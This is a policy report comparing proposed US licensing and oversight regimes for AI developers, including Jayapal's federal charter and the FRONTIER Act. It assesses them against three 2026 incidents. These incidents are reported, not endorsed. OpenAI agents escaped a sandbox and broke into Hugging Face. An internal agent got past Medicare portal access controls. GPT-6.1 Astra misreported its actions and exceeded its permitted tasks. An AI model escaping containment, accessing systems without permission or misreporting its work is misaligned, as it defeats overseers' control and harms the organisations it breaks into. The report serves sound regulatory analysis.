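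To get a federal license to release a high-risk system, a company would first have to show in an isolated government testing facility that the system is safe. Officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing it after release. The company would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. One inspector might switch off a product that hospitals rely on, so a bill would have to specify who could reverse the order and how quickly.

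In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal also proposes an outright ban on deploying models with catastrophic risks. These include any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". Read literally, the last phrase would extend the ban to every chatbot, since any of them can help a fraudster write a convincing email. A statute would need to set a threshold for how much a model can help with crime before it is banned.

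Other terms would require companies to get authorisation to use copyrighted works and to pay for them, and would bar companies from using certain data about people's location, shopping and health. Companies could not compel employees to train the systems meant to replace them. A tax on certain uses of data would help fund payments to all Americans. States could pass stricter laws, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act would not allow, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal terms.

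### The case for a charter

Jayapal argues that the harms of AI have a common cause in the business models and market power of a few companies. In her view, Congress has treated these harms as separate problems, which allowed lobbyists to stall one narrow bill at a time. She also argues that fines come too late because AI can spread harm faster than a court can act. At a hearing she hosted in September, a mother testified about her 19-year-old son, who died after following ChatGPT's advice on drugs.

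Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, endorsed the framework. Banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have had to meet public terms for generations, she said, and AI companies "should be no different". Her article *Slippery slop* makes a broader case against self-regulation. Meta set up schemes to oversee itself from about 2018, and jury trials later revealed that it had concealed evidence of harm to children. Khan wants Congress to consider mandatory tests, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest AI companies.

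Another argument for a charter is based on limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. The premise is that someone will insure against, regulate or compensate for the harm a company does to others. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, points out that this premise fails for a catastrophe, and concludes that the state should license frontier developers before they sell shares to the public. A charter is a natural way to attach conditions to limited liability.

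In the subtitle of a podcast interview with Jayapal for *Organized Money*, Dayen (2026) asks why the country needs new regulations if it does not enforce existing law. According to Khan's article, product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies. Jayapal's office answers that a charter would confirm how those laws apply and make a breach of them a charter violation, with "serious, mandatory consequences". That helps only if officials are willing to impose the consequences, and an agency that hesitates to fine a company will be much more reluctant to close it.

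### What comes from banks and what from weapons

Jayapal's office says the act's round-the-clock oversight, safety mandates and separation of businesses come from national bank charters, and that its testing before release comes from the controls on nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

| Part of the framework | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | National bank charter | The OCC, not Congress, grants a bank's charter, which has no expiry date |
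| Round-the-clock oversight | Standing teams of examiners at the largest banks | Smaller banks have no standing team |
| Quarterly certifications | Banks' quarterly financial reports, which their officers attest | Safety has no agreed accounting rules |
| Separation of businesses | The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, and the law that keeps most commercial companies out of banking | Congress was partly protecting deposits, which AI companies do not hold |
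| Government testing before release | Military testing of weapons | Reactor operators run their own tests, and the NRC checks them |
| Shutdown on an inspector's order | The NRC's power to suspend a licence at once | The NRC's resident inspectors cannot do this alone |
| Board seats and union recognition | Neither; German company law gives workers seats on large companies' boards | American bank law reserves no seats for workers |

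### Who would need a charter, and what they would have to sell

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company". The term could cover only firms that train large models, or also anyone who adapts a model or builds a product on one. The definition matters more here than in the other proposals because a chartered company could not own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. If a bank that trains its own fraud detector counted as an AI company, it would have to give up either the detector or its banking business.

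Companies can avoid a law that defines its subject too narrowly, as happened in banking. For years, the rules that kept commercial companies out of banking defined a bank as a firm that both took demand deposits and made commercial loans. Retailers and other companies bought banks that did only one of the two, until Congress closed the gap in 1987. A compute threshold would be harder to avoid and would spare most ordinary businesses, but it would also exempt many of the companies whose use of personal data Jayapal wants to control.

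The framework would also let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that when asked on 1 December whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest one of them, Jayapal said it would. Amazon rents out computing power, sells access to other companies' models and develops its own. It also owns part of Anthropic, and the framework would prohibit cross-equity stakes. Google, which designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and owns the leading search engine, would have to break up into several companies.

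Glass-Steagall is evidence that such a split is possible. Banks had a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. But deposit-taking and underwriting did not depend on each other the way a model depends on its computers, and Google designs its chips partly around its models. Regulators also allowed more and more exceptions to the separation from the 1980s, and Congress removed most of what was left in 1999.

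Jayapal mainly wants to stop the owners of chips and clouds from controlling the models that need them. The effect on safety is less clear. A developer that rents all its computers has to keep its weights on another company's machines, which creates more places they could be stolen from. But that company could also cut off a dangerous model even if the developer refused to.

### Closing an AI company

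Jayapal's office says that AI companies that don't comply "get shut down". Common Dreams describes the loss of a charter as a corporate death penalty for particularly egregious conduct, which is a much narrower threat. With so many conditions, a large company would almost certainly break one every year, so a bill would also need smaller penalties. The framework already has some, including orders to separate businesses and criminal liability for executives who offend recklessly or repeatedly.

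Closing a bank is practical because another institution can take over its main obligation, repaying depositors. The FDIC usually prepares in secret, finds a healthy bank to take the deposits, closes the failed bank on a Friday and has the branches open again on Monday. If it finds no buyer, it can run a temporary "bridge" bank or pay depositors up to $250,000 each from an insurance fund that banks finance. A dollar is worth the same at any bank, so most customers notice little except a new name.

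If a developer lost its charter, its customers could move their files to a rival, but not the model. A company that has built software around one model has to rewrite its instructions and test everything again, and the new model may fail at things the old one did well. Anthropic's customers faced this when Fable went offline in June. A charter authority could require a notice period, but that would defeat the purpose if it had revoked the charter because the model was dangerous. The remaining developers might also lack the computers to serve everyone at once. Jayapal's separation rule would help with this, because the data centres would belong to another company and could run a replacement model.

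**Model weights.** The FDIC pays a failed bank's creditors by selling its loans, which does not usually endanger anybody. If a dangerous model's weights were sold, the model would still be dangerous in the buyer's hands, but deleting them would destroy evidence and probably the company's most valuable asset. The FDIC runs a special procedure for failed banks, whereas an AI company would by default go to an ordinary bankruptcy court, where creditors would press for a sale. Congress would need to require the government to take custody of the weights first. It could then allow a sale if the company had lost its charter over an issue such as copyright.

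Employees who expect their company to close start looking for other jobs, and at an AI company they include the people who guard the model weights. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC offered the bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay. A charter authority would need money for similar offers on the first day of a closure. Most of the researchers would then join the surviving developers, leaving the industry more concentrated, which is the opposite of what Jayapal wants.

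A very large company would be difficult to close even with all of that in place. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Revoking its charter would leave suppliers and their lenders claiming roughly $414 billion from a company with no business. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion, so pension funds would probably share the loss. When Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $200 billion in assets, the government feared runs at other banks and protected every deposit, including those far above the insured limit.

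Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that House progressives drafted a resolution in October that would commit Congress to refusing bailouts. It would deny "exceptional regulatory support" as well as money, and a bridge company that kept a closed developer's service running might count as such support. An insurance fund that AI companies paid into beforehand would fit the resolution better. Without one, the companies would know that the threat to close a leading developer is not very credible. The largest banks must file plans for their own orderly failure, and a charter could require the same of AI companies before they grow too large to close.

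### Approval by Congress

American legislatures used to charter banks one at a time. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States for 20 years in 1791 and let the charter lapse in 1811, after the vice president broke a Senate tie against renewal. In 1832 it voted to renew the Second Bank's charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill. State legislators tended to give charters to their political allies. New York responded in 1838 by letting anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank, and since the 1860s the Comptroller of the Currency has chartered national banks.

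Jayapal's framework would bring back the older method for the largest companies. Congress's approval would presumably take the form of a law, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot change legal rights without presenting the measure to the president. Every large AI company would then need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the signature of a president who might be in a dispute with it. If Congress never voted, the company would have little to appeal against.

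The number of charters would also be a problem. If 100 companies were worth more than $1 billion, Congress would have to approve 100 charters at the start and then renew about ten a year. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed fewer than 300 laws. Committees would also fight over who heard the applications. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel on AI in November to protect their own jurisdictions.

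A congressional vote happens in public, unlike Commerce's letter, and a single official could not grant a charter as a favour. But Khan complains that money has distorted Congress and that even popular bipartisan measures often fail to get a vote, which is a strong argument against giving Congress this job. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also want rules that reach beyond a few frontier developers, and would have a new expert agency enforce them. The authority could decide every application on published criteria, and Congress could keep a fixed period to overturn its decisions on the largest companies.

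### Objections and prospects

Detailed criticism of the charter from industry or scholars was hard to find in early December, perhaps because no bill text exists. The closest objections are to government control of AI in general. Sam Altman argued for a "lighter touch" and accepting some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that companies, not governments, should control a kill switch, in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Bill Gates called such a switch "not enough" and preferred continuous automated monitoring.

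Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal complained that licences protect established companies. That complaint is stronger against a charter that even the smallest start-up would need. Jayapal would reply that breaking up the largest companies makes room for new ones, but a two-person company could hardly fill three reserved board seats and employ a chief safety officer. The simplest remedy would be to exempt firms below some size.

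Jayapal introduced a narrower bill in 2021 that would have barred dominant platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it. The charter combines that idea with rules on unions, copyright, taxes and testing, which would give opponents of each part a reason to work together.

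## How the proposals compare, and how they would have handled three events of 2026

The main proposals answer the same five questions very differently. In the table, "not stated" means that the drafters left the point to a later statute or regulation.

| Proposal | What needs permission | On what evidence | Who watches afterwards | When the model changes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
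| Regulatory markets (2020, 2023) | The private regulator, which developers must hire | Its clients' safety record | The private regulator | The private regulator decides | The private regulator, under its contract |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework (2023) | The company | Its programmes for testing, risk management and incident reports | An independent oversight body | Not stated | Not stated |
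| CAIP's bill (2024) | Chips, training, holding weights, release | Scored applications, with a forecast of abilities | A new federal agency | New permit for substantial changes | The president, in an emergency |
| Romney group's bill, S. 5616 (2024) | Nothing, but officials can veto a release | The developer's own tests for five kinds of threat | Almost nobody | Unclear | A Commerce under secretary, before release |
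| Salvador's scheme (2024) | Training, then each deployment, including internal use | Forecasts, then agreed experiments | Agency inspectors | Notice and sample tests for safety fixes | The agency |
| Wills's supervision | Training above a threshold, unless the firm accepts supervision | Reports, documents, interviews | Government supervisors | Supervisors decide | Supervisors |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Nothing, but developers must cooperate with tests | Government tests with no pass mark | The Energy Department | Firms that substantially modify a model have the same duties | Nobody |
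| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Nothing, but developers wait for an evaluation | Tests by CAISI | Certified assessors, for automated research | Not stated | Nobody |
| Commerce's letter (June 2026) | Foreign access to two named models | None published | Nobody named | Unclear | Commerce, by letter |
| Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | Release in the United States, once the tests prove sound | The body's own tests | Not stated | Not stated | The body, before release |
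| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The verifier | A safety framework, assessed twice a year | The verifier and a Commerce under secretary | A new public report | The commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| ARI's plan (August 2026) | Nothing | A safety framework that meets federal standards | Government examiners, later with verifiers | The framework must still meet the standards | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
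| Jayapal's charter (October 2026) | The company, and the release of high-risk systems | Government tests and sworn quarterly statements | A charter authority | Not stated | A federal inspector |

Only CAIP's bill and Salvador's scheme would require a developer to get official approval for a particular model before training it. Salvador's is also the only one with an explicit gate before a developer uses its own model internally. Jayapal and Hassabis put their gates at release. The Romney group's bill comes close to having a gate at release, but a developer may go ahead if officials do nothing.

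Blumenthal and Hawley, Wills and Jayapal would license the company or its right to train, so a regulator might approve a developer without examining every model. The FRONTIER Act and the regulatory markets proposal instead license the private body that checks the developer.

The two schemes that require a permit for each model date from 2024. Most of the 2026 designs rely instead on a power to stop a model. That power is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time, so the fourth column matters more for these designs than for the older ones.

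Three events at OpenAI in 2026 offer a rough test of how much difference the proposals would have made. The answers are this report's inferences from the proposals' texts. They assume that each proposal was law, with its agency fully working, by the start of the year, which favors all of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. Agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and downloaded private code. An internal-only research model did most of this, with some involvement from the released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the breach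 on 21 July.

S. 5616, Hassabis's standards body, OpenAI's own blueprint and the release test in Jayapal's charter would have changed nothing, because they apply at release and the main model was never released. S. 2938 might have covered the model through its duty to participate, but only if the Energy Department had known about the model and asked.

CAIP's bill and Salvador's scheme would have required permission before training. Both also address the right risk, since CAIP's agency would score protection against the model escaping and Salvador's board would review the security of every site that holds it. But officials would have judged a plan written months before the tests. OpenAI presumably trusted its own isolation, and a reviewer reading a description of the system seems unlikely to have found the holes that the company's engineers had missed.

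The attack happened during a safety test, which is awkward for every approval scheme. To learn how dangerous a model is, testers have to remove some of its safeguards and try to elicit its most harmful behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as part of the explanation. A regulator that demands strong evidence about hacking would cause developers to run more of these tests, on stronger models, and each test gives a model a chance to escape.

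Drug law offers a partial solution, since the FDA can object before the first human trial as well as before sale. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to notify it before testing a new model for dangerous abilities, then have a few weeks to object to the containment. None of the 13 designs makes this a separate step. It would take less work than a full review of the model because officials would only need to inspect the test environment.

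Supervision would have had the best chance of producing an earlier warning. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Examiners under Wills's or ARI's proposal could have read OpenAI's records of these signs as they came in. A FRONTIER Act verifier has the same access, but its reports may be six months apart, and the signs appeared only weeks before the attack. Supervisors might also have read the records and waited to act, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

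The FRONTIER Act's incident rule is less useful here than it looks. Counting from the detection on 19 July, a 72-hour report would have been due on 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public. The only basis for an earlier deadline is the U.S. House of Representatives text, which starts the clock when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A government lawyer could argue that staff who saw a model leave its test environment already had those facts, however they interpreted them at the time. The argument would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", a reportable incident that the bill does not define.

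The proposals also differ on who decides when a paused training run can safely restart. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them. In late September it halted some training again after further incidents. Under Salvador's scheme, a board could have kept a run stopped until the board was satisfied, and Wills's supervisors could have done much the same. Under S. 2938 or OpenAI's blueprint, the company would still have decided alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could have stepped in, but only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove about a run that is already paused.

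### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the access controls on a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The company told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

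So the harm was small and the delay was long. Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, show where the time went:

- 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it did by 12 August during a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- 29 more days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.
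- Nine more days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard.

None of the designs would have required permission for this particular task. CAIP's and Salvador's permits might have covered the model, if it was large enough, but an official who approves a model for training doesn't approve each question an agent researches. Salvador's gate on internal use might have applied if OpenAI's staff were using the agent for ordinary work, but it would not have applied if the run was part of training or evaluation.

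A reporting rule can shorten the 29 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report would have been due by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before the email, if the model was above the compute threshold and the episode counted as a loss of control. OpenAI could dispute that it was a loss of control, because the agent took some statistics and file names, which is far less serious than the disasters the bill mainly deals with. The episode clearly doesn't fit any of the other types of reportable incident.

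Even then, Australia might not have heard any sooner. The report would go in confidence to an under secretary in Washington, who must limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and to state attorneys general who have asked for such reports. The reporting section doesn't require anyone to tell the owner of the system that the agent broke into. Congress and the president would get an annual summary, anonymised and combined with other cases, starting by 1 January 2028. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework is better on this point because it includes a public database of significant incidents, though it sets no deadline. A sensible amendment would copy data-breach laws and make the developer notify the victim directly.

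The first 54 days are harder to eliminate by law, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But ARI's examiners or a FRONTIER Act verifier could have asked in the spring how long the company takes to find out what its agents did, and an answer measured in months would itself have been a finding.

The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs at 2:42 in the morning, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident low-impact and took the portal offline that evening. Three days later, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was right to complain that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Canberra. But officials who receive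 embarrassing reports may want secrecy as much as the company does, so a rule on reporting should also set a date for publication. The incident has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In the company's own tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

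A pre-release gate was least necessary in this case, because the developer stopped itself. CAIP's bill and Salvador's scheme would have required approval before release, and Jayapal's charter and a mature version of Hassabis's body probably would have too. OpenAI's blueprint would have made the company wait for CAISI's findings. If GPT-6.1 had reached officials for review, the result would most likely have been the same.

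They might not have been able to act on what they saw, though. S. 5616 limits the tests to the bill's five listed threats. A model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did would pass, unless that behavior made one of those threats more likely. S. 2938 includes tests for "scheming", but a bad result has no legal effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, deception counts as an incident only outside a test designed to provoke it, so what OpenAI's testers found would probably not have been reportable. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model. If OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 without an announcement, the public would have learned nothing about it under most of these laws.

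The episode resembles a failed update under one of the FDA's change plans, where the new version misses a pass mark and customers keep the old one, as they kept GPT-6 Astra here. But the FDA agrees the pass mark in advance, while OpenAI set its own and could have moved it. That is a weakness, because a developer may be tempted to relax its pass mark when a rival is about to launch, and I would not want to rely on every developer resisting every time.

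Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor. CAIP's agency would have had 60 days to decide on a deployment permit, and the Romney group's office 90 days for a first review, so either scheme might have delayed the repaired model until 2027. However, there is little public evidence that an outsider confirmed the repair, and OpenAI had named its embedded assessors only the day before the release.

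If officials decide whether to allow a model's release, its developer may stop judging that for itself. Drug companies with marginal products often file anyway and leave it to the FDA to reject them. An AI developer might likewise apply to release a model it would otherwise have shelved, and a tired reviewer might approve it. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to certify, before applying, that the model passes the developer's own published tests.

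### What happens inside the company

In the first two events the model did its damage before any customer could have been involved, and the third involved a model that never reached a customer. Explaining the September decision, Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants models to be safe inside the company too, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. This strongly suggests that the bar is lower for models used only inside the company.

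There are decent reasons for a lower bar for internal use. Employees know what they are handling, the company can monitor every session, and someone has to run the model to fix it. But an internal model is often the developer's strongest, with the fewest safeguards, and it runs close to the company's own code and weights.

Salvador would close the gap by requiring a certificate for internal use. I think that is too blunt, because developers run hundreds of experimental versions and a certificate for each would overwhelm any agency. It would also leave out training and testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. The FRONTIER Act is too lax, relying on summaries from large developers, normally quarterly, and on the top tier's verifiers. Under the bill, even sharing a model with an outside company doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

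ARI's plan is the most convincing of the three because its standards apply to internal models and its examiners could check whether staff follow them. It would be stronger if it also required a developer to show an examiner its containment before giving a new top model both reduced safeguards and any route to the internet. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI took a similar step on its own, resuming training of its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

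### Thresholds that drift

The threshold of 10^26 operations, which dates from 2023, appears in S. 2938, S. 5616, the FRONTIER Act, Salvador's scheme and ARI's plan. Some researchers have estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to roughly a third of the previous year's level. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, less than 4% of the threshold. By 2028 it would take about 4 × 10^23, below even the much lower threshold in CAIP's bill. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models cross 10^26, and the regulator spends its time on those.

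The drafters know this, but some of their fixes are weaker than others. Under S. 2938, only Congress could approve a new definition. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to set the threshold where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of progress in algorithms, yet it oddly allows only increases. The under secretary has to review the threshold only every two years, and a change can't take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

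Thresholds based on training computation also miss things that happen after training. Even the FRONTIER Act, which counts later training, has no rule for the computation behind a large "teacher" model whose answers train a smaller one. None of these thresholds counts how many copies of a model are running. At Hugging Face, part of the danger came from the number of agents, which shared technical information and coordinated without human direction.

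None of this would have affected whether the company was covered in the three events, since OpenAI would meet any plausible test. Spending and revenue identify the few largest developers more reliably over time than computation does, so a law could attach most duties to the company and use a compute threshold only to trigger a notice and a round of capability tests. This would still miss a small firm with an unusually efficient method, so the regulator needs the power to lower the threshold.

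### Weights that nobody can recall

All three events involved models running on OpenAI's own computers. The company could halt the runs, review what the agents had done and, in September, quietly keep customers on the older version. If it had published the weights of any of these models, it could not have done any of this for copies that other people ran.

Every stop power in the table fails once people have downloaded a model, because officials cannot shut it down on other people's machines. Of these tools, only a required decision before publication works. Only CAIP, Salvador and, for high-risk systems, Jayapal would make the developer wait for that decision, though Hassabis's body might eventually do so too.

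A published model also affects how the FRONTIER Act applies to other developers. The weapons part of the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". Once somebody has published a model that gives such help, the developer of a closed model could argue that its own product adds nothing. A later exclusion supports the opposite reading, since it exempts only information that people can get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A court would have to reconcile the two provisions unless Congress put the second phrase in both.

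A more basic limit of American gates is that they bind only developers within reach of American law. A laboratory abroad can publish weights that Americans can download the same day. Hassabis would apply his tests to models from any country, which could keep unapproved models off the big American hosting sites and cloud services but would do little about private copies. Strict rules for domestic publication still make sense when an American model would be the first to offer some dangerous ability, but much less sense when it only matches what is already available.

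### Staff and money

Most of the American drafts rely on CAISI, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. By its own figures from 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is several times better funded than CAISI, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers and the institute has no power to license them. Either body may have grown since these figures were published.

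If a skilled tester costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 33 testers and no computers. The Federal Reserve's standing teams had 15 to 20 people for each large bank. Supervising five frontier developers with teams of that size would take 75 to 100 people and cost $22.5 million to $30 million a year in staff alone. That is a small amount compared with the money involved in AI, and well below the $100 million a year that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI.

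The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, argues that licensed verifiers can draw on the greater capacity of the industry's own specialists, while Commerce sets the licensing criteria and intervenes only in an imminent catastrophe. This is persuasive for routine work, because five very large developers would generate ten reports from verifiers and about 20 summaries on internal use a year, which a modest office could read properly.

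Incidents are different because the under secretary must review every report that a developer files, and nobody knows how many there would be once companies start searching billions of past agent runs. Officials would also have to license the verifiers, judge when to revoke a licence, and be ready to defend an emergency order at a hearing. The bill allows expert panels to advise on licences, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also lists an annual report by the Comptroller General on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. Both would help, but neither provides staff to handle incident reports that arrive overnight.

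The money could come from the companies. The bill already charges large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of the register, and a one-sentence amendment could widen it. Hiring would take longer. A regulator that Congress creates in 2027 will compete with the developers, the verifiers and the British for the same few hundred testers.
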